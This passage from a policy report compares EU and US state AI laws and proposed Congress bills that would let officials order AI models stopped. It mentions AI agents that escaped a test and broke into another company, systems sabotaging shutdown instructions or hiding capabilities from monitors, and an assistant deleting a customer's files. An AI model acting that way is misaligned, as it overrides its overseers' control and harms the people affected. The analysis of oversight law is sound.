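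If they don't, who supervises a user depends on who owns it. The AI Office alone supervises the software company, because the company made both the model and the system. It also supervises the subsidiaries as users, because they belong to the same group. The French authority supervises the customer in Lyon. It can order that customer, but not the subsidiary, to stop, although both run the same software on employees with the same rights.

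The French authority can ask the AI Office to look into the provider and may wait four months to hear whether the Office will do so. An order from the Office would then protect workers in all 27 countries. Until then, each national authority can act only against the outside customers on its own territory, one at a time.

A business deal can change which authority supervises the assistant. If the software company sells its French subsidiary in June, the subsidiary becomes an outside customer, and supervision of its use passes to the French authority in the middle of the case. If a customer starts selling the assistant under its own brand, that customer becomes the provider of the rebranded version. Because the customer did not make the model, a national authority supervises the rebranded version while the AI Office supervises the original. The two authorities could then reach different conclusions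 about almost identical software.

The AI Office can also choose whether to order the company to withdraw the assistant or, as the model's supervisor, to ask it to restrict the model itself. A withdrawal order is more sensible for a fault in one product, and the Office can enforce it with daily penalties.

The state laws hardly supervise the product at all, so they don't divide supervision in this way. Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, but they do not clearly settle whether a subsidiary is a third party. If it isn't, use by the subsidiaries could count as internal use, which a developer in California covers in its confidential risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

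### Gaps and overlaps

A true gap exists where nobody has to stop a model and no official can order it stopped. The clearest example is a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally. No AI law plainly requires the developer to halt unless it has promised to, and the Commission's claim to jurisdiction after an escape is untested. California's lawsuit may partly fill this gap under general law, and several bills in Congress would address it directly. Copies of open-weight models on private computers are another gap, which a new law could do little to close because an order would still have to reach every holder. The gap is smaller in the hiring case, where two companies must stop the tool but nobody must repair the model.

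Overlapping powers create a different risk, which is that each authority waits for another to act. After the July attack, federal, state and European officials all investigated OpenAI. Each could reasonably have expected another to act, and nothing obliged any of them to go first. The company assistant case has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the French authority can act against customers while it waits for the AI Office, but it doesn't have to. Overlapping duties on companies are more useful, because one company's delay does not excuse the other. An employer must suspend a dangerous tool even if the firm that made it is already working on a repair.

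In the table, "duty" means the actor must itself stop or correct something, and "power" means it can order others to do so. "Report" means it sends or receives incident reports. The EU duties in the table currently apply only to banned practices and will extend to high-risk systems from December 2027.

| Actor | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315 (from 2027) | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
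| Developer of a model | Report | Report, and a duty if its framework promises a halt | Report, and a duty if its framework promises a halt | Gap where it has promised nothing |
| Firm that builds a system on the model | Duty | Nothing | Nothing | Overlap with the deployer in the EU, gap in the states |
| Business that uses the system | Duty | Nothing | Nothing | Overlap with the provider in the EU, gap in the states |
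| Private person with a downloaded copy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Gap |
| Company that rents out computing power | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Gap |
| National market surveillance authority | Power over systems and their users | Nothing | Nothing | Overlap with the AI Office |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Power over models on the market and some systems | Nothing | Nothing | Gap for unreleased models |
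| State agency that receives reports | Nothing | Report | Report | Gap, because it cannot order a halt |
| State Attorney General | Nothing | Report, and can sue for penalties | Report, and can sue for penalties | Overlap with other states |

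## Bills in the US Congress that would let a federal official order a stop

Several proposals in the US Congress would let a federal official order a company to stop an AI model, a power that no official has under the state AI laws. None is law as of early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. A group of senators has discussed another version but has not published a text, and Anthropic has circulated its own bill.

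Both House bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants the House to pass it in the remaining weeks. He would be well placed to reintroduce it in the next Congress because in January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

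### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines a shutdown capability with a power to order a stop. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of an incident or of a breach of the law or the terms of service
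- shut the system down

The list does not mention training, so the bill, unlike SB 1047, would not clearly require a company to be able to halt a training run. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but could require a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would then verify this, for example by inspecting the company's premises.

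A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a shutdown could last until the Secretary or the court ended it.

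Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year, so only a company that earned more than this from a system could pay it and still profit. Homeland Security would have to offer the company a hearing before imposing a penalty. It could also refer the case to the US Attorney General, who could ask a judge to enforce the order.

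### What must happen before Homeland Security can act

Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. But the Secretary could act only after an incident, and only if it fell into one of these categories:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
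- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario")

The incident must also happen outside red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. If a test showed that a chatbot with millions of users could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the Secretary could not order the company to shut it down on that evidence. If a terrorist then used the chatbot's instructions, the second category might apply, but only once 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million.

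The bill mentions "a credible risk" of an incident only in the passage on the capabilities that companies might need. A company might therefore have to be able to slow down a risky system before an incident occurred, but the Secretary would have no authority to make it do so.

In another respect the trigger is very easy to meet, because three of the four categories require no harm. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to finish a task faster, because the assistant has pursued a goal nobody intended. The main protection against an excessive order would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

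### Whether the July 2026 breach would have qualified

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have covered that breach.

The first obstacle is the bill's exclusion for testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still looking for answers to the test when they attacked.

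The second obstacle is the definition of a covered company, which must offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released only that month, had earned nothing in 2025.

Read literally, the bill's definition would not cover any new model in its first calendar year, when its developer has the least experience of how it behaves. A court might avoid that result by treating successive versions of a product as one technology. Homeland Security could also change the definition, because the bill requires it to update its coverage rules every year.

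If OpenAI had lost both arguments, the breach would have fit the loss-of-control category, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. But the attack was already over, so an order could only have limited what OpenAI did next.

The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The drafters were therefore probably thinking of products that customers already use, which may explain the mismatch.

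### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model before any incident occurs. The model must present an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The scale of harm is the same as in SB 53 (more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage).

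The emergency power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary could therefore halt a training run, or forbid a company from letting its own staff use a model it had never sold. This would close the clearest gap in current law. The power would apply to any company, regardless of revenue, that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

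The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, 2027. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 10, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, unless a final order replaces it sooner. It also lapses a week after the hearing decision, so a decision early in April would end it before April 15.

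A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Suing would not automatically suspend the order.

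Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly different version. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them, not someone independently running a downloaded copy.

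This bill fits the July breach better because it covers internal use and does not exclude testing. The Secretary would still have had to find that OpenAI's models presented an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The actual damage was far below $1 billion, but a group of agents that could escape a test and break into another company might plausibly have attacked something more important next. That possibility would have made a provisional order to pause similar tests defensible, but a final order would have needed better evidence.

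### Independent verifiers and a single federal route

Commerce would get information from independent verifiers as well as from developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's precautions kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. If the verifier found an unacceptable and imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

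The Secretary could reject a referral or act without one. At first, the Secretary could act only without a referral, because companies would have up to a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first suitable one.

The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such action would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

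This clause matters because the government has already acted without a dedicated AI law. In June, it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. A week later, LawAI commented on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act and argued that the incident showed the need for a transparent and legally sound federal process. LawAI opposed passing that draft as written, but wanted a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws.

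Under the clause, the government could still use export controls to restrict a model for a reason other than catastrophic risk, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military. A developer that suspected catastrophic risk was the real reason would have to prove it in court.

### Which state laws would survive

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears meant to cover existing laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets.

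States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection laws, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. The clause also does not mention shutdown requirements or bans on releasing dangerous models. A state might still pass a release ban like the one New York dropped, provided the ban did not require developers to get outside approval before release.

Developers' promises would remain enforceable despite the override. The bill would require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue over violations. They could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. They could also seek an injunction to secure compliance, which they cannot do under the three state laws. If a company had promised in its framework to halt a model, a judge could order it to keep that promise.

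Critics still objected to the override. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for changes to the bill and also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

On November 19, Trahan published a new outline under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would then presumably give way to the bill's 72-hour deadline, but a state could still require reports within a day. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by the end of November. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

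Another House proposal announced the same day, the SAFE AI Act, would also set a floor and, like the first, exists only as an outline. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as including emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

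Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft bill in the Senate. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

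The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that they debated new powers for the Secretary of Commerce. A power to block releases might not cover a model already on the market or one used only inside a company. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

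Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by first showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that some critics said this lets technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. That is a weak objection to this bill in particular, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures. The requirement to go to court first is the more important difference, and it would benefit Anthropic, which could receive such an order.

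| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | At once after the determination, but companies have 15 days to report an incident | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | At once if there is no time for notice | A Commerce hearing, then a federal district court after a final order |
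| Senate draft | The government, possibly the Secretary of Commerce | The government judges a model unsafe | Not settled | A federal court, if the company sues |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Depends on the court | The court decides before any block |

### Whether officials should have this power

Supporters can argue first that an order would be faster than a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI four months after the July attack, while a Secretary could sign an order on the day the evidence arrived. But a quick order helps only if officials know about the danger. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security might wait 15 days for a company's report. The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although the 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency and not necessarily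 to Commerce. These deadlines, and how well companies monitor their own models, may affect the outcome as much as the power to order a stop.

A developer usually knows its model better than any official, and OpenAI paused its own work twice in 2026. But a developer that stops loses money and falls behind its competitors. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, because companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. An official also needs to know less to order a short pause than to run a laboratory. It may be enough to see that the danger is serious and that nobody can yet rule it out. An order without an end date, as under the Kill Switch Act, is harder to justify with so little knowledge.

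*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) raised a more serious worry, that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The Kill Switch Act requires an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, but its loss-of-control category is so broad that an administration that wanted to punish a company could probably use it as an excuse.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower trigger and its orders expire, but a company's model could be stopped for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. A company that earned $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $1.2 billion in revenue over that period. Anthropic's bill protects companies better against this, but stopping a model would take longer. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short if the government had its evidence ready. It would be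 longer if the evidence was technical and incomplete, which would often be the case in the first days of an incident.

The risk of misuse would remain even if Congress did not create a power to order a stop, as the June export directive showed. A law that defined the grounds for a stop, required written reasons and ruled out other ways of ordering one could give companies more protection than they have now.

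A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the model. If a hospital used it to sort emergency patients, a sudden halt might be dangerous even if the order was correct. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider fallback systems and disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its capability rules. It does not expressly repeat this requirement for emergency orders, though a proportionate order should take these factors into account. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users or uses, so an order could exempt hospitals, but its emergency provisions do not require the Secretary to consider them.

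On balance, there is a good case for a short emergency power, especially over models that a company uses only internally, because no customer or foreign regulator can intervene. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing one. It would be safer for companies if a judge could review a provisional order within days. Requiring the Secretary to plan for essential services would also make it safer for the public.

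### If both House bills passed

If Congress passed both bills as introduced, Homeland Security could lose its new power under the Kill Switch Act in the most dangerous cases. The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's orders the only federal means of restricting a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section.

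Homeland Security could probably still act on a past incident that did not threaten a catastrophe, for example by ordering a company to suspend a system that had sabotaged a shutdown instruction. But if the same system were about to attack the power grid, only Commerce could clearly order a halt. Homeland Security might argue that it was responding to the earlier sabotage, not the coming attack. The developer could then ask the district court in Washington to block the order and also challenge it in the D.C. Circuit under the Kill Switch Act.

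The order in which the bills passed could also matter, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing its laws. If the Kill Switch Act passed second, Homeland Security could argue that Congress meant the department's power under that act to apply in full. A court would probably try to give effect to both laws, but during the first emergency nobody could be sure how it would rule.

The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to build a shutdown capability, but the Kill Switch Act could ensure that covered companies were technically able to obey an order from Commerce. Some companies would have to report the same incident twice, to Commerce within 72 hours and to Homeland Security within 15 days. Congress could remove the conflict over orders by adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section and specifies which Secretary acts first.
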